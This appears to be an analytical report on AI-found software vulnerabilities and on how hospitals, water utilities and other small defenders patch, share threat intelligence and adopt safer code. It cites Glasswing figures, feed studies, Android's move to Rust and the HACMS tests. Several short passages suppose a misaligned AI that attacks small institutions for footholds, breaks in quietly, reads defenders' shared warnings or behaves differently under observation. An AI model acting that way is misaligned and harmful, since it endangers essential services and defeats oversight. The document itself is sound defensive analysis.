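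CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own search of open-source software found another 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches at over 9,300, about 7 percent of the flaws, and notes that the data come from only 33 organizations. Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the real share is probably higher.

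Anthropic publishes more detail about its open-source search. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

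The rows are not strict subsets of one another, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. It had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws, so up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported, although some may be duplicates. Anthropic says the delay is due to limited capacity.

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The 629 patches amount to under 2 percent of the 37,966 findings, but those findings include flaws that maintainers had not been told about. In May, maintainers had patched 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them (75 of 530), and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most maintainers were still early in their 90-day deadline. Five months later, the number of patches had grown a lot, but so had the number of reports.

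Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from that May, said that finding flaws used to limit progress in software security, and that the limit is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it is too low, because the slow cases were still open.

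This resembles the queue in Yun and colleagues' model, with AI speeding up arrivals more than patching. Between early September and early November, the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629, about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is smaller if some reports are wrong or describe flaws that don't need fixing.

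### Disputes over the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is Anthropic's most persistent critic on this subject. He uses the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 entries marked as fixed by November, 15 more than in September.

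The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same two months, so the two counts clearly measure different things. Garrity has also tracked 442 officially numbered flaws that Anthropic discovered, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. A flaw can have an official number without having a patch, but the gap suggests that the ledger's figure is too low. He is right that Anthropic should reconcile its records. Even by the higher count, most of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

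The quality of the findings is also in dispute. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic's 94 percent confirmation rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Results can be much worse without a human check. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up for it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had not yet assessed nine.

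Such errors make more work for defenders than for attackers, even if both use a model with the same error rate. A maintainer has to investigate each report and then make sure a fix doesn't break anything, while an attacker can try an exploit and drop it if it fails.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that partners have patched almost nothing and that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust figures they can't check. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. But it also sells the model, so outside verification would be valuable.

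Patching goes faster when an organization fixes its own code. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests patches, used a weaker model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed mostly to owning the code, since open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. The town's utility lacks this advantage because it can't rewrite the program that runs its pumps.

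### Equipment that is hard to update

Even a finished patch can be hard to install on a medical device or an industrial controller, the small computer that operates a pump or valve. A hospital usually can't change the software in an infusion pump on its own, because the manufacturer must check that the change won't affect the dose. Staff may also have to find each pump and take it away from a patient. These devices often stay in service for more than a decade, sometimes longer than the manufacturer supports their software.

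The water utility's controllers have to run day and night. If an update fails, the town may lose water, so the technicians want to test the update on identical equipment first and install it when demand is low. A small utility may not have identical equipment. Its contract may also allow only the contractor to change the controllers, and the contractor has other customers.

AI could shorten some of this work by predicting which functions an update might break or by writing the tests, but restarting equipment in a hospital's busiest ward would still be disruptive. Some repairs don't require a shutdown. After attacks on US water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. Teams developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water kept running, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion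 behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). The article doesn't give a success rate, and those teams had more expert help than most utilities can expect.

Defenders can also protect equipment without patching it. The utility could disconnect its controllers from the internet, and the hospital could put its infusion pumps on a separate network. Anthropic recommends that organizations tighten default settings, require a second form of identification at login and keep detailed logs, because these measures don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. They take effort to set up, but a single measure can block attacks on many different flaws.

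Users who are slow to patch will soon have less time before attackers learn the details of serious flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish these flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a patch is available, the company will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Anthropic argues that other models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them private for months no longer works.

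Suppose a hospital installs patches every 90 days, so a patch released at a random point in the cycle waits between zero and 90 days. The chance that the hospital is still unpatched when the details are published rises from one-half under the old rule to two-thirds under the new one, and its average time exposed after publication rises from about 11 days to 20. The change could still be worthwhile if it makes maintainers produce patches sooner or if attackers would have found the flaws anyway. Anthropic will also agree on separate timelines for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy, which may cover the pump controllers.

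### Organizations that adopt late

Many institutions don't install even the easy patches quickly. The term "trailing-edge organization" comes from Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, who cite a UK government survey of businesses:

| Practice | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|
| Policy of applying security updates within two weeks | 32% |
| Two-factor login | 40% |
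| Any staff training in cybersecurity in the past year | 19% |

The survey measured policies, not installed patches, so the share of businesses that actually update within two weeks could be higher or lower. It also covered businesses in general rather than hospitals and water utilities. But most businesses hadn't adopted these measures, even though none of them requires advanced AI.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been fairly reasonable. There have always been more vulnerable organizations than skilled attackers with time to exploit them, and an attack takes skilled labor at many steps. Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs $5,000 in labor and has a 2 percent chance of producing a $100,000 ransom. The expected ransom is $2,000, so the attacker would lose money on average. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the same clinic becomes profitable to attack, even though its defenses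 haven't changed. Attackers would also develop exploits earlier, so the clinic couldn't catch up just by copying what the best defenders do today.

Firms tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack, and they rarely pay for the harm to people whose data they lose. A clinic that doesn't invest in security can't reach the defensive saturation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

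So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws AI has found. Garrity knew of attacks using only two of the 442. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, which Todd describes as roughly the usual rate. These counts are some evidence against an immediate surge in attacks. However, they cover only newly found flaws, and a clinic that is years behind on updates is vulnerable to old ones too. Attackers may also have exploited some flaws without anyone noticing.

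Criminals' behavior is a poor guide to what a misaligned AI would attack. If the AI wanted computing power, hidden footholds or disruption, it might attack a clinic that no criminal would bother with. Attack rates on small institutions may be low only because few people have had a reason to attack them.

### Programs for small defenders

OpenAI has a comparable program called Daybreak, which offers AI models for cyber defense to approved organizations. By September 2026 it included about 2,000 organizations, among them security companies and police forces. That month OpenAI committed $1 billion to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which subsidizes access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. Eligible groups include water systems, electric utilities, local governments and small banks. According to Help Net Security, the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI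 products, and the company hopes recipients will use the credit within six months.

A defending agent costs about $79,000 a year at the price of the 15-minute matches in the previous section, so $1 billion would run roughly 25,000 agents for six months. But the United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems alone. Even if all 2,000 approved organizations had been water utilities, they would have made up only 4 percent of those systems.

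OpenAI is also running a pilot for public agencies and water systems that offers guided training and direct help with checking findings and coordinating repairs. This help may matter more than the credits, given Cleaveland's evidence on human coaching. OpenAI has not said how many organizations are in the first group.

Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia attended a recent OpenAI meeting, and together they serve more than half the US population. Attendance doesn't show that they have better defenses. Measures of coverage also depend on whether one counts people or utilities. A program could protect most Americans' water by reaching the largest utilities and still leave tens of thousands of small ones unprotected. Such a program would seriously hinder an attacker trying to cut off water to half the country, but not one that could succeed by compromising any single utility.

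Small institutions can now also apply to Anthropic for access. In October, the company merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams other Claude models with fewer safeguards, and created three levels of access. Regional hospitals and municipal utilities can apply for the broadest level, Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days. This partly addresses lawmakers' objection, reported by Quartz (2026), that restricting the program's findings could leave smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already changed its rules in May to let partners share key information outside the program.

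Defense Access gives a hospital less capability than an attacker might have. In a test of complex offensive operations, the model's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts at the Defense Access level. They blocked none at the next level, where the model completed 34 of the 50. Only organizations can apply for that level, and applications take a few weeks. These restrictions make it harder for criminals to misuse the model, but they also limit how realistically a small hospital can attack its own network to find weak points. A misaligned AI running without safeguards would face no such restrictions, so it could do more than a defender using the same underlying model.

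### Protection from the center

These figures could mean that small institutions will stay behind, because installation happens locally and takes staff, money and downtime. But vendors and cloud providers could close much of the gap by protecting their customers centrally. If Mozilla fixes 271 flaws in Firefox, a hospital whose browsers update automatically benefits even if it has no AI of its own.

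Anthropic is relying partly on central protection. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the company was working with vendors to build the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers would receive alerts or suggested patches without using the model directly. This could spread good defenses much faster than approving institutions one by one, though the work was still at an early stage. Some local steps would also remain. In Claude Security, for example, a person must approve each patch.

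Murphy and Stone point out that many customers of companies like Apple and Google have enough custom software and equipment to need separate protection, even though they benefit from those companies' security spending. Suppose a hospital has 100 systems, and an attacker has an independent 2 percent chance of getting into each. The attacker then has an 87 percent chance of getting into at least one. If vendors reduce the risk to 0.1 percent for 90 of the systems, the overall chance falls to 25 percent, and about two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the ten systems that the vendors don't protect.

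That would help the hospital a lot, but an attacker that could choose among ten such hospitals would still have about a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one. Central protection therefore does more to stop an attacker that needs many institutions at once, or one in particular, than an attacker that will accept any of them. It also makes the vendors more important as chokepoints.

The evidence so far suggests that vendors can centrally protect browsers, cloud services and other software they update themselves, but that a lasting gap in protection will remain for pumps, medical devices and custom programs. It doesn't show how much of a typical hospital's or utility's technology falls into each group. Anthropic's public counts don't show this either, because they stop at the release of a patch, and the company warns that a released patch won't necessarily be widely installed.

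Better data would include the time from a patch's release to its installation at small institutions, separated by whether the vendor or the institution updates the system. If central protection is closing the gap, breaches at small institutions should fall as vendors update more of their systems, even where local staffing stays the same. If local installation is the main obstacle, many breaches should still exploit flaws that already have patches, and giving a utility an AI without extra staff should change little.

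Organizers of the assistance programs could test this by randomly assigning utilities to receive AI access alone, AI access with a technician's help, or a service in which a vendor installs the updates. They would record how many patches each utility had installed after two weeks and whether the water kept running. Each group would need about 116 utilities to give an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 32 to 50 percent in the share that install updates on time. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, OpenAI's partner in its pilot, could probably recruit that many, since it already sends threat warnings to thousands of public agencies, hospitals and utilities.

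## Field data on sharing threat intelligence

A hospital that can't install a patch may still be able to block an attacker that has already struck someone else. The earlier victim detects the attack and extracts an *indicator*, which might be the internet address the attack came from, a file's fingerprint (a short code calculated from its contents), or a pattern of behavior. It then sends the indicator to others, whose firewalls and antivirus programs block whatever matches. Security specialists call such information *threat intelligence*. If sharing worked perfectly, only one institution among thousands would have to notice each new attack for the rest to block it.

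Some of this information passes through an *information sharing and analysis center* (ISAC), which collects warnings from its members and distributes them. Organizations can also subscribe to *threat feeds*, lists of indicators that providers update continually. Researchers have measured how much these feeds contain and how quickly they report new threats.

### Ten organizations an hour

Suppose an attacker strikes one organization every six minutes, always with the same tools, and gets into every organization that hasn't yet received a warning. The number of victims in the first day depends on how long the warning takes to reach everyone else:

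| Warning takes | First victim detects the attack | Each victim has a 10% chance of detecting it | Attacker is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| One hour | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| One day | 240 | about 240 | 2,400 |

The second column of victims is approximate, and the last one again assumes that the first victim detects the attack. Once warnings take a minute, most of the remaining harm comes from victims that don't notice they have been attacked. If AI makes both the attacks and the warnings ten times faster, the number of victims stays about the same. But if the attacker strikes all its targets at once, even an instant warning comes too late, unless someone detected the attacker's preparations.

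Warnings also have to reach organizations that can act on them. If a warning arrives after one minute but only half the organizations block the attack, the attacker still gets into about 120 of them in a day. The attacker would have gotten into only ten if every organization had blocked the attack after an hour.

### What feeds contained before AI agents

The standard measurements predate AI agents. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. They grouped the address feeds by type of threat and measured the share of addresses in each group that appeared in only one feed. The share was 73 percent for addresses that scanned the internet for weak systems, 88 percent for addresses that tried to guess passwords, and over 97 percent for the other four types.

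To estimate what the feeds missed, the researchers used a *network telescope*, a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so repeated attempts usually come from scanners. The telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scanning feeds together listed under 2 percent of them. The feeds listed around 10 percent of the more active scanners. Most of the scanning feeds listed addresses with a median delay of one to three days after the telescope first recorded them. An attacker compromising ten organizations an hour would have 240 to 720 victims in that time.

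Some feed entries were wrong. One feed listed addresses belonging to GitHub, where many programmers store their code, and another listed one belonging to Dropbox. A hospital that automatically blocked every entry could cut itself off from services it needs. An attacker might submit false indicators to cause this. Defenders who want one-minute warnings therefore have to accept some of these errors or find a way for software to catch them, because a person wouldn't have time to check the entries.

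Expensive feeds had similar gaps. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared feeds from two leading vendors, which they accessed through an internship at one of the vendors' customers. Subscriptions from leading vendors cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, more than most small utilities can afford. For the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5 to 4 percent of a group's indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, based on only 44 indicators.

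If the two feeds were random samples of equal size, this overlap would mean that each vendor saw only about 5 to 8 percent of a group's indicators. Ten such vendors would together see roughly 40 to 55 percent. The true figures could be higher, because the vendors probably watch different victims. A hospital that relies on one feed could therefore miss most of a group's indicators, and pooling feeds could help a great deal.

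The customers that Bouwman and colleagues interviewed worried less about missing threats than about wasting their analysts' time. One customer, at an oil and gas company, said other companies in the sector often warned his team before its paid providers did.

### What later studies found

Delays continued after these studies. In *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024) tracked when 16 providers published indicators for six critical vulnerabilities from 2023. The first indicators appeared between two and 30 days after each flaw was publicly announced, with the longest delay for a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Once providers began publishing indicators for the MOVEit flaw, they released 44 percent of the eventual total on the first day and had released 98 percent five days later. Most of the researchers work for a company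 that sells threat-intelligence products, and six flaws are a small sample. Still, even two days is longer than the few hours that the PaperCut attacker needed.

Shared detection rules can take much longer to spread. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 8.4 million copies of rules written in YARA, a language for describing patterns in malicious files, and found only about 94,000 different rules after merging near-duplicates. The median delay before a rule was copied into another public collection was 4.2 years. Curated vendor feeds had no such delay, which suggests that the delay comes from how people maintain the public collections. Many of these collections are archives that defenders may not be using.

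The same study measured the time between the disclosure of a new kind of malware and the appearance of the first public rule for it. For WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted organizations worldwide in 2017, a rule appeared the same day. For QakBot, which began as a tool for stealing bank details and later helped other malware get in, it took more than 12 years. Commercial antivirus programs may have detected QakBot much sooner, but the contrast suggests that volunteers respond fastest to highly visible attacks, which would favor a misaligned AI that broke into systems quietly.

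Other results are more encouraging. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) studied a community that formed during the pandemic to share information about malicious websites. Existing detection systems had already detected 58 percent of the domains on the community's blocklist when they were listed, but only 25 percent of those related to COVID-19. Sharing therefore added most where the threat was new. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a tool that collects indicators from social media. Of 1,126 indicators that also appeared in six public feeds, the tool found 18.7 percent before the feeds did. Automated collection can evidently save some time, though the feeds were at least as fast for the rest.

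*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) compares classes of free sources. Public reports from leading security vendors added the most coverage, 29.6 percentage points. Without them, US government alerts came first with 27.8 percent. The study didn't test paid feeds. The low overlap that Bouwman and colleagues found means that almost everything in a second feed would be new to the subscriber, yet the paper interprets it as a sign that paid feeds would add little. None of these studies measured whether the extra entries would stop any attacks.

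### Why victims withhold information

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 specialists who routinely produce threat intelligence at five organizations. Seventeen worried about exposing private information when they shared it. A record of an attack can contain employees' names and a map of the victim's network, so someone has to remove these details and keep those that describe the attacker. Most of the work was still manual or used simple scripts, and only three of the 18 used language models for it. The paper also cites a measurement in which 67 percent of security vendors analyzed threats but only 17 percent shared what they learned.

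Companies have other reasons to keep quiet. A report might become evidence in a lawsuit by customers whose data the company lost, or it might reach the press. Vendors earn money from exclusive information. They also vet their customers, partly so that attackers can't subscribe and find out what the vendor has detected. A misaligned AI that had broken into one member of a sharing group could read the group's warnings and learn what its members had detected.

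*Free-riding* is a further problem. Suppose preparing a warning costs a clinic $1,000 in staff time and saves nine other clinics $200 each. The group would gain $800, but the clinic that did the work would lose $1,000. If every clinic avoids that loss, nobody sends warnings, although all would be better off if everyone did.

AI could lower that burden. Vasan and colleagues tested three recent language models on records from 49 malware samples and five replayed attacks. When told to put privacy first, the models found nearly all the identifying details the researchers had planted. They also separated malicious indicators from normal activity better than fixed rules did. But they recovered only a fraction of the indicators, and the researchers concluded that an expert still had to review every step. For now, that review would probably rule out one-minute warnings about anything complicated.

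### The 2015 Act and the center for local governments

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses some of the legal risks. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing indicators and defensive measures if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, protects what companies share with the government from disclosure under public-records laws, and limits regulators' use of it against them. The Act doesn't require anyone to share a warning or act on one. It also doesn't protect a company from lawsuits over the breach itself, and it does little about embarrassment or free-riding.

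Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Lawmakers revived it that November until January 30, 2026, and then extended it to September 30, 2026. It is unclear whether they have renewed it since. A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, and the Act keeps protecting information that companies shared while it was in force. But without the Act, a company's lawyers would have to weigh each new exchange under other laws, so a warning that takes minutes could take days.

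The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments and would exist without the Act. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it. Federal funding for MS-ISAC ended in September 2025, and it now charges membership fees for services that used to be free. It was still operating in late 2026, as OpenAI's pilot partner. The fees are most likely to drive away small towns and utilities, which can least afford to replace the service. Each one that leaves stops receiving MS-ISAC's warnings, and the remaining members no longer learn about threats it would have detected.

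### When every attack looks different

The main objection to relying on indicators is that an AI can change them. Altering a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint, so an AI that rewrites its malware for each target makes the old fingerprint useless. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for more effective sharing but warns that AI agents could change tactics at machine speed, though it doesn't measure this.

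In the earlier example, suppose the attacker changes its tools and addresses after every five organizations, or every 30 minutes. Warnings that take an hour then always arrive too late, and all 240 organizations attacked that day become victims. If warnings take one minute, only the first organization attacked with each set of tools and addresses becomes a victim, for a total of 48. If the attacker changes its tools and addresses for every target, all 240 become victims however fast the warnings are.

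Simple indicators had limits even before AI agents. The largest feed of file fingerprints that Li and colleagues collected had 944,257 entries, almost none of which appeared in any of the other seven feeds. Some of these files may have been aimed specifically at Facebook users, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that attackers were varying their files. Luo's malware experiment is more direct evidence, because its blocklist never raised an alert.

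Defenders reply that some things are harder for an attacker to change. An intruder who wants to steal a hospital's records still has to find them, gain permission to read them and send them somewhere. The security researcher David Bianco's *Pyramid of Pain* ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. File fingerprints are at the bottom as the easiest to replace, addresses are slightly higher, and the attacker's methods are at the top. The ranking is based on experience, not measurement.

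Servers and other infrastructure may also last longer than files. Li and colleagues compared feeds from 2016 and 2018, and in three that tracked malware, more than 40 percent of the 2018 entries were also in the 2016 versions. Many of these were servers that attackers used to control infected machines. But one of the three feeds almost never removed entries during the study, so some of those servers may have been inactive for a long time. Most feeds of hijacked computers shared no entries with their 2016 versions. An attacker that can easily hijack new machines could presumably replace its addresses without much trouble.

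Vincenzo Iozzo of the security company CrowdStrike has claimed that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all its infrastructure. Each detection could therefore be a major setback for the attacker, but only if other defenders are warned. The small overlap between leading vendors' threat intelligence suggests that one vendor's detections often didn't reach another's customers.

There is also little evidence on behavior. Luo's malware got past a defense that looked for unusual behavior, though only after several generations, so behavior can change as well. Warnings about behavior are also harder to write. Ten of the 18 specialists in the survey by Vasan and colleagues had trouble matching what they saw to standard descriptions of attackers' methods. The language models identified some methods that fixed rules had missed, but had difficulty supporting every claim with evidence.

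A shared description of behavior would have to be very accurate to replace simple indicators. If it recognized half of the attacker's variations, an attacker that changed everything else for each target would still get into about 120 of the 240 organizations. To limit the attacker to ten organizations, the description would have to recognize about 96 percent of the variations. It would also have to avoid blocking normal work. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* found one widely shared rule so broad that it flagged harmless files 1,337 times.

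### Warnings between AI developers

If the attacker were a misaligned AI, its developer might be best placed to describe its behavior. The developer could run copies of the same model in isolation, record how they search a network or cover their tracks, and send the patterns to defenders. Copies of one model might share habits that are hard for them to notice or change, but this is speculative, and a capable model might behave differently under observation.

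In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That July, the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a center for sharing AI security information. There seem to be no public measurements, comparable to those for threat feeds, of how quickly developers warn one another or how much they leave out.

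The usual reasons for not sharing would be especially strong for a developer whose own model was the threat. It would have to admit that it had lost control of its product, and it could face lawsuits and lose customers to the companies it warned. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might not help, even when in force, because it covers threats to computer systems. A warning that a model had deceived its developers in testing, but had not yet attacked anything, may not qualify.

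## Long-run data on safer software design

A patch or a warning has to reach every institution before the attacker does. If a flaw never existed, a hospital has nothing to install, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing when to attack. Memory-safe languages and formal verification are the two main ways programmers can rule out whole classes of flaws. The data on both go back years, mostly to before AI could write much software.

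### One name that is too long

Suppose a hospital program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a patient's surname, and the eight bytes after that hold the location of the instructions the program will run next. If the program copies in names without checking their length, an attacker can send a 24-byte "name" whose last eight bytes replace that location. The program then runs whatever instructions the attacker chose. Programmers call this a *buffer overflow*. In a *use-after-free* error, a program keeps using memory it has given back, which an attacker may be able to fill with harmful data. In Heartbleed, another memory error, a program read past the end of its data.

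The older languages C and C++ leave most of these checks to the programmer, while Rust, a *memory-safe* language, builds them in. A Rust program checks the length before it writes and stops if the data won't fit. The long surname could still crash the program, which matters in a hospital, but it couldn't give the attacker control. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that uses memory after its owner has released it. Programmers can bypass some checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need to work with hardware and with older code in other languages.

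*Formal verification* can rule out more bugs. Programmers write a *specification*, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. Programmers might test surnames of 10, 16 and 24 bytes, while a proof covers all lengths.

### Android's new code

Google has moved much of Android's new code to Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 by 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they fell below 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The industry norm is about 70 percent. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell along with their share, so the falling share doesn't just reflect other flaws becoming more common.

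Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Vander Stoep, who works at Google, puts the figure for Rust at 0.2, based on a single flaw in about five million lines. Because that estimate rests on one flaw, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1, which is still about 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if they had found only 1% of them, Rust's rate would be 50 times lower.

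About 4 percent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had memory flaws at the same rate as C code, they would contain about 200. The one known memory flaw, a buffer overflow in an image decoder, never reached a public release. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it, by surrounding the data with areas that no program may write to.

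Google didn't have to rewrite all of Android to get these results. Developers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, so the total falls once new code stops adding to it. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 memory flaws:

| New flaws per year | Share of existing flaws fixed per year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 50% | 419 | 401 |
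| 0 | 20% | 328 | 107 |
| 0 | 50% | 31 | 1 |

Better searching alone leaves about 400 flaws indefinitely, because new code keeps adding more. Safe new code brings the number toward zero even if searching doesn't improve, though the benefit takes longer to appear. Android is between these two cases, since Google's developers were still adding almost as much C++ as Rust in 2025.

Safe code doesn't seem to slow developers down. Google's Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than its C++ changes, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

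### Hacking a helicopter in flight

DARPA's HACMS program tested formal verification against skilled attackers on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Both relied on seL4, a *microkernel*, or very small operating-system core that keeps other programs apart. According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) in *The HACMS program*, seL4's proof rules out buffer overflows and use-after-free errors in the kernel and guarantees that the kernel protects data from unauthorized reading and changes.

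The kernel has only 8,700 lines of C. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), its developers found 16 bugs in that code through testing and, while verifying it, another 144 that testing had missed.

The attackers were professional penetration testers known as the Red Team. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they had all the relevant documentation and source code, and that they tested the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. DARPA says they could take control remotely at the start. By the end, DARPA was confident enough to let them attack the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard.

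The defenders hadn't verified everything on board. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the quadcopter's main computer ran less critical programs inside an ordinary Linux system, and ran ground communications and other critical functions as separate seL4 components. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that attackers could still disrupt a camera but couldn't reach the flight controls. For the helicopter, the Red Team wrote a virus that could get in through a USB port. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the verified software secured the helicopter against attacks in flight.

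These tests are good evidence that a small verified core can contain a break-in, even when attackers have the source code. A water utility could use the same design to keep its pumps running after an attacker got into its billing system. But the Red Team was human, and an AI attacker might search the unverified parts much more thoroughly. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) also calls the cost of verified components such as seL4 substantial.

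### Fixing 423 flaws in a month

Mozilla has mostly taken the other route with Firefox, finding flaws and fixing them one at a time. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, more than in the whole of the previous year. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the sources:

| How the bugs came to light | Fixed in April 2026 |
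|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, in the Firefox 150 release | 271 |
| Other internal searches, about two-thirds of them with AI | 111 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. Some of the bugs it has described were 15 or 20 years old. The AI had to build a test that triggered each suspected bug, which screened out most of the false alarms that are a serious problem for other maintainers. More than 100 people still contributed code to the effort. An attacker would usually need to combine several of these bugs, because Firefox confines each website's code to a *sandbox* with few privileges.

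Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, has called the defects "finite" and said defenders can finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. His engineers were more cautious and wrote that they hadn't found them all yet. In an August advisory for Firefox 154, Mozilla (2026) listed at least two more high-impact use-after-free errors, both reported by an OpenAI researcher. These could be new flaws or old ones that the spring searches missed. If there are fewer defects left to find, the number found each month should fall even when Mozilla searches just as hard.

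Mozilla also used a single design change to counter a recurring kind of attack. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox by altering *prototypes*, shared templates that many parts of a JavaScript program use. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla locked the templates by default. Its engineers later found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of the AI's searches, all of which had failed. But design defenses can have flaws too. The AI found a gap in the checks of another sandbox, which isolates code that Mozilla didn't write.

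Every released fix also exposes people who don't install it, because attackers can study the change. If a patch adds a length check to the surname field, attackers know to send a long surname to any hospital that still has the old version. Mozilla usually keeps its bug reports private for several months after a fix, but anyone can read the changed code. April's 423 fixes therefore gave attackers up to 423 clues for attacking old copies of Firefox. Finding flaws before release avoids this problem, as *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes, and so does using a programming language that prevents them.

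### Half a million lines in eleven days

Old code used to be too expensive to rewrite, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) suggests this may be changing. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its 535,496 lines were in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. In May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate them into Rust in 11 days.

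1. He and the model spent about three hours writing a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. AI agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model translated all 1,448. Two other copies reviewed each translation and looked for reasons it was wrong.
3. The model worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. It fixed the remaining failures until Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks, passed on all six platforms.

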